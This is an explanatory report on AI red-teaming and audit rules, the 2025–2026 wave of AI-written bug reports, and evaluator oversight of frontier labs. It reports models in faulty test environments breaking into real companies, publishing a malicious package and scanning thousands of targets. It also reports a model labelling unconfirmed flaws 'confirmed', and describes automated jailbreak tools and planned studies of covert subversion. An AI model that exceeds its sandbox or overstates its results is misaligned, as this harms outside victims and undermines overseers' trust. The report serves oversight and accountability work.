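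OWASP's advice addresses test quality more directly than any of the American laws, but it is voluntary. It will help a buyer who wants a good test and doesn't know what to ask. A buyer who only wants a document for a customer's questionnaire has no reason to follow it, and could use its warning signs to identify the cheapest vendors.

The warnings are good evidence that practitioners see a quality problem, but they don't show how common it is, since a single bad vendor could prompt one. Nobody has published a count of AI tests that consisted only of stock attacks. Buyers of penetration tests have lacked a comparable figure for 20 years.

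### Starting with a low standard

Lawmakers had a good reason to wait before writing stricter rules that set a minimum length for each test and listed required methods. Participants in CSET's December 2024 workshop acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no established best practices. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* found that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A detailed rule could oblige companies to keep buying tests that no longer revealed much, and developers could tune their models to pass them.

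A low standard can also help build the expertise that a higher one requires. Auditors gain experience, officials see what audit reports contain, and both learn what the first rules missed. At a hearing on AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill as "a good first step". Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, and warned that a register without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The Chamber represents businesses that may have to pay for audits, but its prediction matches what happened with penetration tests.

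The history of the card rules partly supports each side. The standard became stricter, but after two decades it still set no minimum length for a test. By then thousands of companies had budgeted for cheap tests and many firms made a living selling them, so both buyers and sellers would have resisted any tougher rule.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance when to revise a rule. In Illinois, the engrossed text requires a state agency to publish a report each year, starting in January 2029, that includes any changes the agency recommends to the law. The first report is due a year after the audits begin, before many companies have got used to a particular kind of audit.

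Lawmakers and buyers can also ask for facts that don't depend on agreed testing methods. Illinois already requires auditors to name the people who worked on the audit and describe what they did. It could also require auditors to report how many days they spent, whether anyone attacked the model, and how much access they had. Once methods improve, lawmakers and buyers could adopt CSET's suggestion to require testing a model with and without its safeguards, to show how much difference the safeguards make.

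Starting with a low standard is easier to defend for frontier developers than for ordinary companies. Illinois may receive only about ten audit reports a year, so its officials could read each one and ask why one auditor spent three days on work that took a different auditor three months. If thousands of businesses had to file reports on their chatbots, officials would probably check only that each business had filed one.

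## Automated testing and the flood of machine-written bug reports, 2025–2026

Bug bounty programmes depend on staff who can read every report outsiders submit. In 2025 and 2026, many programmes received more reports than their staff could handle, because language models could produce a long, plausible report in minutes, whether or not the bug existed.

### When a report costs a dollar

A hunter who had to spend hours writing a report had good reason to check the bug first. Suppose instead that a report costs $1 of computing and earns $500 if it is valid. The hunter can then expect to profit from any report with a better than one in 500 chance of being valid. At odds of one in 500, 500 reports cost the hunter $500 and contain one real bug on average. If the client's staff cost $100 an hour and need an hour to check each report, the client spends $50,000 checking them all.

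The client's checking time for each real bug is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are valid. At one hour a report, a fall in that share from 25% to 5% raises the cost of each real bug from 4 hours to 20. Someone must also repair the bugs. The following invented figures assume that each repair takes 10 hours:

| In one month | Before the flood | Many bad reports | Many good reports |
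|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports received** | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| **Share that are valid** | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| **Real flaws** | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| **Hours of checking** | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| **Hours of repair** | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| **Total hours** | 70 | 150 | 350 |

Bug reports can overwhelm a small team whether they are good or bad. Bad reports more than double the work without revealing any extra flaws, and good ones create even more work, though they make the software safer.

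### curl stops paying

This happened to curl, a free program for transferring data that manufacturers build into phones, cars and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, published unusually detailed figures. While the bounty was working well, the project received about six reports a month. Of 477 reports, 73 revealed vulnerabilities and another 92 revealed ordinary bugs, according to his *curl bug-bounty stats*. If each report took an hour to check, that would be about six and a half hours of checking per vulnerability.

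In 2025 the share of reports to curl that revealed a vulnerability fell below 5%. In May, Willison (2025) quoted Stenberg's announcement that curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text. Stenberg added that the project had yet to see one valid report made with AI help. In January 2026 he announced the end of the bounty, which closed on 1 February. He mainly blamed slop for the fall in the share of valid reports, but suggested that hunters might also have found most of the easy flaws early in the programme. If so, the share would have fallen somewhat even without AI.

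The low-quality machine-written reports then stopped. By April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them revealed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Almost all the people submitting reports now used AI.

Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement in the reports, though ending the bounty may have helped. More capable models also appeared in February, and developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

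The better reports put more strain on curl's developers. In May the project was receiving more than one a day. For each, the developers had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and draft a public warning. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the project had never experienced such pressure and that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

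The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, a break that Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The developers rested and worked on other parts of the program. They had feared a flood of reports when they reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of them valid, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

A month without reports was good for the developers, but criminals could use the same AI tools and had no reason to wait until August to look for flaws. Stenberg thought the break probably hadn't given them an advantage, but said he didn't yet know. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough that the project brought the release forward by a few weeks.

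### GitHub, Intel and Google change their terms

Large companies can hire more staff than curl, but they changed their programmes too. GitHub, which hosts software projects, first told researchers to include a working demonstration of each attack. It said they were welcome to use AI if they checked the results. For minor findings that led to a small improvement, it began sending GitHub merchandise instead of money, much as Netscape had done in 1995.

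In July GitHub (2026) split its bounty in two, citing a growing queue and a need to reduce "noise". Anyone can still join the public programme, but researchers without a good record on HackerOne can make only four submissions while they establish one. Researchers who have found, for example, one critical flaw or four medium ones can join a private programme that pays much more:

| Severity | Public programme | Private programme |
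|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty payouts by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw had previously earned at least $20,000.

In September, Intel replaced its bug bounty programme, which had offered up to $100,000 for a flaw, with one that accepts reports but offers no money. Bounty hunters had found 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities Intel fixed in 2020. Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* guessed that AI-written reports were a factor. The decision is weak evidence of AI's effect on bug bounties, because Intel gave no reason for it and, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*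 noted, AI may have had less effect on research into hardware, which is a large part of what Intel makes.

On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027.

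Google kept its main bounty open, although it was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and the average report had become three times as long. In *Expanding Transparency*, it announced that reports submitted from 1 December that earned $10,000 or more would be published automatically, at least 30 days after the bug was fixed. This revives part of what Bugtraq once offered, because hunters can study good work and see what Google considers serious. They can also give the reports to their AI tools, and Google says it wants to help both the hunters and the tools.

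Smaller projects had fewer choices. TYPO3, which makes free software for running websites, ended its bounty because reports took too much of its security team's time and it had no budget to continue. Node.js is a widely used system for running web software. Since February, newcomers who find a flaw in it have had to contact its security team through a chat group, according to the project's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

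### Identity checks, automatic rejections and a fee

The platforms wanted to keep bounties open because bounties are their source of income. Lee (2026), HackerOne's vice president of operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the company received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Public programmes that covered open-source code had particular trouble, partly because many people ran similar AI tools on the same code and reported the same flaws.

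HackerOne now requires hunters to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty programme, so someone who is banned can't simply open another account under a new name. HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd introduced the same requirement and began banning accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports. HackerOne also gave clients more control over who can submit to their public programmes and how many reports they receive.

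HackerOne's AI agents close reports that are clearly spam, duplicates, out of scope or of no security importance, and they now handle almost half of all reports. The company says they are at least as accurate as its human analysts on these simple cases, but this is its own measurement, and mistakes may be hard to notice. If agents close 5,000 reports and are wrong about 1% of them, they reject 50 that deserved attention. A person reviews a closed report if the hunter comments on it, which should catch some mistakes, but a newcomer may assume the rejection was correct.

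Some programmes have tried to discourage weak reports by making each one cost money to submit. Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project, requires researchers to destroy one SOL, a unit of cryptocurrency, for each report they want considered for a bounty (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). If that cost a researcher $50 and the bounty were $1,000, a report would be worth sending only if it had at least a 5% chance of earning the bounty. If a report cost $1, a 0.1% chance would be enough.

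A submission fee discourages people who send hundreds of guesses and barely affects someone who has tested an attack and seen it work. But a hunter who finds a real flaw loses the fee if someone else reported it first, and hunters already bear most of the risk in a bounty. Refunding the fee for every valid report, including duplicates, would be fairer and would still deter guessing.

Most of these measures favour people with a track record. That is sensible for a programme with a long queue, but bounties became popular because unknown people with unusual ideas could find what the experts had missed. Such people can still take part through GitHub's four submissions and, to a lesser extent, through Node.js, but invitation-only programmes exclude them.

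### What the machines found in curl

A maintainer who ignores AI-assisted reports will miss real flaws. Three AI tools that read source code, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, prompted curl's developers to make 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that these tools are far better than older code analysers. His judgment deserves some trust because he has no product to sell in this field and had spent a year complaining about AI reports.

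Two other scans show why it matters who does the counting:

| | Mythos, an Anthropic model | OSS-Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported as vulnerabilities** | 5 | 45 |
| **Vulnerabilities, according to curl's developers** | 1 | 5 |
| **Ordinary bugs** | 1 | 36 |
| **Not flaws at all** | 3 | 4 |

The Mythos report called its five findings "confirmed" before anyone on the curl team had confirmed them. After several hours of work, the team confirmed only one. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with very few mistakes. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) rates that scanner's findings as high quality, even though only 11% were vulnerabilities. One suggested fix would have made curl less safe by replacing correct code with code that contained the flaw the scanner had warned about.

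A company that counted every finding could claim 50 vulnerabilities from the two scans, but the people who had to repair them counted six. For automated penetration testers too, the seller's count of flaws is much weaker evidence than a count of those that an independent client reproduced and fixed.

curl is also an unusually difficult target, since experts have examined it for decades and earlier AI tools had already found many of the easier bugs. Mozilla used Mythos on its Firefox browser and had much more to repair. One reader of Stenberg's blog put the number of defects at 271. Another quoted Mozilla as saying that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because few projects can afford months of an elite researcher's time, and attackers can now get some of the same results cheaply.

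The scanners examined source code, while a penetration tester usually attacks a running system. An AI agent could probably find the flaw in the invented retailer's order pages by trying another order number and noticing a stranger's name on the page. A two-day checkbox test would probably miss it, so a cheap AI test could be an improvement for small companies.

Automation helps less when the tester has to know what a business intended. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, gave the example of a refund process that customers can abuse (Help Net Security, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, 2026). Each step may work as the programmer wrote it, so a tester has to know the company's rules to see that the result is wrong. Sprague has an interest in this argument because HackerOne sells access to human hackers. She declined to predict how long their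 advantage would last.

### What an automated AI red-teaming tool measures

Companies that sell automated AI red-teaming face a similar verification problem. A typical tool contains a library of attacks and often a language model that rewrites them for the product under test. The tool sends the attacks to the chatbot, and a separate model, called a judge, decides whether each response broke the rules. The tool reports the share of attacks that succeeded.

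That share depends on the choice of attacks. If 100 of 1,000 attacks work, the success rate is 10%. Adding 1,000 attacks that no longer work on any product lowers it to 5%, although the chatbot is no safer. The rate doesn't show how likely a real attacker is to succeed, but it is useful for comparing two versions of a product on the same attacks, as long as the developer hasn't trained the newer version to resist those particular ones.

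The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose a tool tries 2,000 attacks and 20 of them really work. The judge recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures:

Correct alarms: 20 × 0.90 = 18

False alarms: 1,980 × 0.05 = 99

Only 18 of the 117 flagged responses, or about 15%, are real problems, even though the judge seems accurate. A customer who accepts the report without checking it will believe that the chatbot failed nearly six times as often as it did. This is one reason OWASP wants a person to check every serious finding.

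Comparisons between these tools and human testers depend heavily on what researchers measure. Suppose an automated attempt costs 10 cents, and a person paid $50 an hour makes 20 attempts an hour, at $2.50 each. The same budget buys 25 times as many automated attempts. If people succeed ten times as often per attempt, they will look better in a study that compares success rates, and the tools will look better in one that compares successes per dollar.

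Automated attempts are less useful when they resemble each other. If a chatbot resists one disguise for a forbidden request, it may also resist 10,000 variations of that disguise. Sprague made a similar point about software, that models trained on similar data don't offer the variety of a crowd. Companies that sell automation provide better evidence, because they would save money by doing without people, yet Gray Swan still runs contests for human attackers and Microsoft's red team still employs specialists in language and psychology.

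These examples suggest that people are still useful for inventing new kinds of attack, while software can repeat and vary known ones more cheaply. A company that tests a simple chatbot after every update may need little more than the software. A company whose AI agent can move money should probably also pay a person to study what the agent can do.

### The work that keeps its price

Clients have less reason to pay for another possible flaw when anyone can produce a hundred in an afternoon. Sprague expects rewards for routine medium-severity bugs to fall, because such bugs are easier to find and more hunters compete to report them. HackerOne's total payments to researchers nevertheless rose 26% in the first half of 2026. Lee said reports had more than doubled since February, so the average report probably earned less, though the best hunters may have earned more.

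GitHub's price lists for its public and private bug bounty programmes give a rough idea of what a company will pay for reliable reports. If 80% of private reports and 5% of public ones are valid, and checking a report takes an hour at $100, each real flaw costs $125 to verify in the private programme and $2,000 in the public one. The $1,875 saving would cover the extra $750 that GitHub pays trusted researchers for a low-severity flaw, but not the extra $15,000 for a high-severity one. GitHub is presumably also paying to keep skilled people interested in its products, since they could take their time and tools elsewhere.

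Access to a client's engineers should also remain valuable. Penetration testers can learn from them what a system is supposed to do, which an outsider using an AI tool has to guess. Bounty hunters usually lack that help, so they are more exposed to competition from anyone who can run the same software.

Repair is now the scarcest kind of work in projects such as curl, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. Companies all over the world use curl for free, and each can hope that another will fund the repairs. Stenberg asked more of them to buy support contracts, but no new company signed up during the July break, when only paying customers could be sure of help.

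Bounty money can fund security improvements to code. Google's bounty refuses reports of product flaws in its open-source software, but it sends researchers to a separate programme that pays for such work. A researcher who uses AI to find a flaw can also use it to draft the repair, giving maintainers a proposed fix along with the report. Maintainers still have to review the fix carefully because, as curl's developers found, a confidently worded AI suggestion can introduce the flaw it is meant to remove.

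## Failed test environments and the terms offered to evaluators, July to December 2026

AI models that can find flaws in software can also exploit them, so developers hire outside firms to measure how much damage a criminal could do with a new model. The tester usually tells the model to break into a fictional company. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies during tests built by Irregular, a start-up that tests frontier models for several developers.

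### Six runs out of 141,006

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

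The instructions for these tests described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it had a live connection because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. In those four, Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which outside computers downloaded and ran. The research model scanned thousands of targets and broke into a real company. Two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything.

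Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic's staff had read a random 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of reading at least one of the six. Alarms help less than usual because the models are supposed to be attacking something, so almost every run looks suspicious.

Anthropic used an AI agent to search the runs, but it missed some. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic found another set of tests with internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It was the earliest known break-in and went undisclosed for at least half a year. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

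### One supplier, four developers

Three other developers soon disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests:

| Developer | Date of disclosure | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three incidents, and later a fourth |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target |
| Meta | Early August | A model broke into another company's systems |
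| Google | 18 September | A model broke into three companies' systems in May |

These figures can't be added together to get the total number of victims, because models from different developers may have attacked the same website. Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected, Martin (2026) reported on 7 August in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. It later confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

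Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one test scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that invented names aren't already in use, but this time they missed a little-known website. In a handful of runs, a model left the simulated network and attacked the real site. Irregular has since switched off the scenario and promised to recheck names before each run, have people read more of the logs, and agree on the details of each setup with its customers.

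Irregular puts the rate of such incidents below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. That sounds reassuring, but the firm runs at least thousands of simulations before each release. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and a tester ran 5,000 simulations, the chance of at least one break-in would be:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, security specialists criticised Irregular's account, which gave no total number of incidents and discussed only the one that began with the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rightly objected that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. A matching name explains why a model attacked that particular website, but not why another published a malicious package or scanned thousands of targets. All of those models had internet access they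 should not have had, and checking names more often would not fix that.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave a fuller account of unsanctioned activity in its own tests that August. It named the models, reported the number of incidents, said when staff detected them and promised an independent review. Irregular, a private company with confidential clients, had less freedom to publish, but it could have reported the number of incidents without naming anyone.

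Constantin argued that if four laboratories had lost control of four models, the cause would be AI capability, but that a single faulty environment was a problem of managing a supplier. The supplier explanation fits the evidence better, though the models' abilities still mattered, since a weaker model with the same internet connection might have done no harm. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, acknowledged in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* that the firm had made an error, but said the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

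Irregular had about 45 employees and usually delivered test results in two or three days. Sharing a small specialist gave the four developers expertise that each would have struggled to build alone, but it also meant that one mistake affected all of them. A less visible fault, such as a scoring error that made every model look less dangerous than it was, could also affect all four. The companies could then release models based on those results, and no outside victim would complain.

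### Contracts that cover faults found later

A commentary in SC Media argues that contracts for AI tests should cover the tester's equipment as well as each job. A penetration test contract sets the scope but assumes that the test environment works as both sides expect. A tester that finds a fault months later, while working for someone else, may have no duty to warn earlier clients.

The commentary recommends that testers keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, its actual internet access, the targets and the model's safeguards. If a serious fault were found, the tester would have to notify every client whose runs had used the faulty setup, no matter whose test had exposed it. Clients could also require the tester to check their past runs and report the result.

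Suppose a tester with 40 clients learns in July that version 12 of its environment had been online since January. If it recorded which version each run used, it can identify the affected clients and call them the same day. Otherwise, its staff must reconstruct months of work from old logs, some of which the firm may have deleted.

The records must describe the actual connection. In the tests that Anthropic's first search missed, both Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood the setup, so a form that repeated the intended settings would have been wrong.

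Large developers can probably get answers from a tester without such a clause, because the tester depends on their business. A retailer that buys one test of its chatbot has much less influence, so it would gain more from the clause. But neither contract would protect the companies that the models attacked, which never agreed to take part. A strict duty to report faults might also discourage some testers from looking for them, unless clients could inspect the records themselves.

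### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment, not Irregular's. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine its internal records of the incident. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

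Even then there was far too much for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI removed confidential information from their report, and the three changed its structure and tone in response to the company's comments. They said the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided.

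The investigation showed that outsiders could learn a lot inside an AI company, but that short visits left them dependent on their host. A longer stay would give them time to notice what was missing. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access to its models, records and staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed the same day, promising "employee-like access".

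### What the evaluators asked for

Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it at publication, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 had signed by October.

Under the letter's proposals, evaluators would have as much access as a company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Developers would bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly. Evaluators would control their own reports and could speak directly to the company's board. Developers could redact sensitive material before publication, but only temporarily and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

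The letter also says that independent evaluators may accept payment, but not payment that depends on their findings, and should have no other significant business with the developer. They would need protection from lawsuits over unflattering conclusions, and funding that would continue even if they angered the developer.

Negotiations over publication were difficult. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that those it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the full text. When Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by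 Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, it said it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report its findings.

The companies had a legitimate concern that an evaluator who had seen one developer's training methods could take them to a competitor. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

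The second measure could slow the growth of evaluators' expertise, because each team would have to finish with one company before starting at the next. Apollo Research, one of the groups that later joined OpenAI's programme, argues that outside evaluators can build up rare expertise by working for many developers. A developer could address the same worry by barring individual staff from moving between projects while letting their employer work for several developers. That would be harder for a small organisation, which may have only one expert in a subject.

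### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigators.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces some of their accompanying statements. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang believed others had left in similar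 circumstances.

The letter urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor models. The three fired employees warned that their dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account the next day, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said it agreed with the letter about the need to monitor models, and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

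It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI did not publish the findings of its investigation, which may contain confidential information, and the researchers say they never received an accusation detailed enough to answer. As with Dan Geer's dismissal from @stake in 2003, colleagues may become more cautious whatever the employer's reason was. If engineers hear that someone lost a job over contact with METR but don't know which conversation broke the rules, they have good reason to avoid METR altogether.

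This matters for embedded evaluation because staff know things that aren't in any document. Written rules about what they may discuss would protect them from breaking confidentiality by accident, and would let the company enforce it without appearing to punish candour.

### Four agreements in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme, with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
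|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people, four months and two public reports |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within the access it receives |
| **Transluce** | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers it can consult |
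| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings |

OpenAI and METR also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI, in a footnote, described METR's main assessment as less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

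Apollo's terms are the best documented, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, a model's covert attempts to defeat its developers' intentions. The claims are that training has not encouraged subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it.

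For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones, and copies saved at different points in training. Apollo can also examine relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, and will have the computing power to run its own tests. This is much more access than a penetration tester typically receives, and it should let Apollo examine how a model came to behave as it does.

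Apollo's two public reports will cover different subjects, one training incentives and the other OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models and the chances of detecting subversion. In each, Apollo must explain its methods and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

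Suppose Apollo finds that a training method rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI could ask Apollo to leave out the details of the method, but it couldn't ask Apollo to remove the finding to avoid bad publicity. If Apollo left out the details, readers would know the conclusion but couldn't fully check it. They would have to trust Apollo, much as a penetration tester's client may have to trust a report it can't judge.

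The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which ones Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

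An engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that managers had ignored a warning before a training run. Apollo could report the warning if it found it in the company's records. Otherwise, if OpenAI declined to confirm the story, readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a great deal of control over facts that exist mainly in people's memories.

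If Apollo's team started when OpenAI announced the agreement, its four months will end in mid-March 2027. The first published reports will show how often OpenAI asks for removals and how much Apollo can explain about them.

### Is this employee-like access?

OpenAI's critics compared these terms with Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

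The missing messages make the limits on conversations more serious. An evaluator who hears something from an employee needs another source before publishing it, and a message written at the time would often be the best one. Employees can also come across a problem by reading a discussion or talking to someone on another team, whereas an evaluator who has to ask for a particular document must already suspect that it exists.

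OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Starting with a small pilot limits the number of people who could leak an unreleased model and lets both sides discover which rules cause problems.

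A company has reason to be careful with an organisation it has never worked with, but METR had already spent six days examining the Hugging Face records. The AI Evaluator Forum had also endorsed AEF-1, a standard for the terms of outside evaluations, so OpenAI had a starting point. The Forum acknowledged, however, that embedded evaluation needs far more work.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the questions they would investigate, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's September pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the terms as support for its much vaguer promises under the White House Accord, without mentioning the pledge. Mother Jones was harsher and doubted that an investigation was independent when OpenAI had so much say over it. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions the magazine describes are real.

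The critics are right that the published terms do not offer employee-like access. OpenAI can still keep its promise in a later phase, and ITPro reported that the company plans further embedded work in the longer term. That plan would be easier to judge if it included a date for wider access. OpenAI also has a new reason for caution, because an evaluator's damaging finding might become evidence in court. California's attorney general sued the company in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

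### Who takes the developers' money

The developers whose models Irregular tests are its customers. OpenAI also offers to pay its outside evaluators, but METR declines payment from AI companies.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix problems in training, which Mowshowitz thought resembled contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that helps improve a model has some interest in finding that the improvement worked. The ITPro and Mother Jones reports on the November agreements did not mention what OpenAI would pay Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire.

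METR declined payment but still faced other pressures. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected what they chose to write and remove.

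## How far AI testing resembles penetration testing

Researchers disagree about how much AI red-teaming has in common with computer security. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming and should adopt its methods, mainly because attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in a model or in the software around it. A company's chatbot may be connected to databases, login systems and web pages, and an attacker will use whichever is easiest to break.

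AI red teams and cyber red teams rarely overlap. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. No cyber team in those papers attacked an AI component, and no AI team reported agreeing terms with the system's owner or scanning the surrounding software. Either kind of team would probably miss a flaw that involves both the AI and the software around it, such as a chatbot that strangers can prompt to use a password it shouldn't have access to.

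Sinha and colleagues particularly want AI testers to copy the rules of engagement, which a tester and client agree before work starts. These set the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and the timetable for repairs and publication, and they give the testers legal protection. Testers must stay within the agreed limits, and the client must let them publish after a grace period. That right to publish is more generous than the terms of most commercial penetration tests, in which the client decides who sees the results.

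Nicholas Carlini, who tested software for a living before he moved to AI, said at a workshop in October 2024 that AI lacked rules for reporting flaws, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. Penetration testers knew whom to tell about a flaw and when, but when he found flaws in AI, he mostly wrote a paper and put it online. It was unclear whom he should tell when a flaw in one model affected every product built on it. As an example of the result, Sinha and colleagues note that OpenAI acted on the 2023 report that ChatGPT was leaking training data, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

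### Three replies

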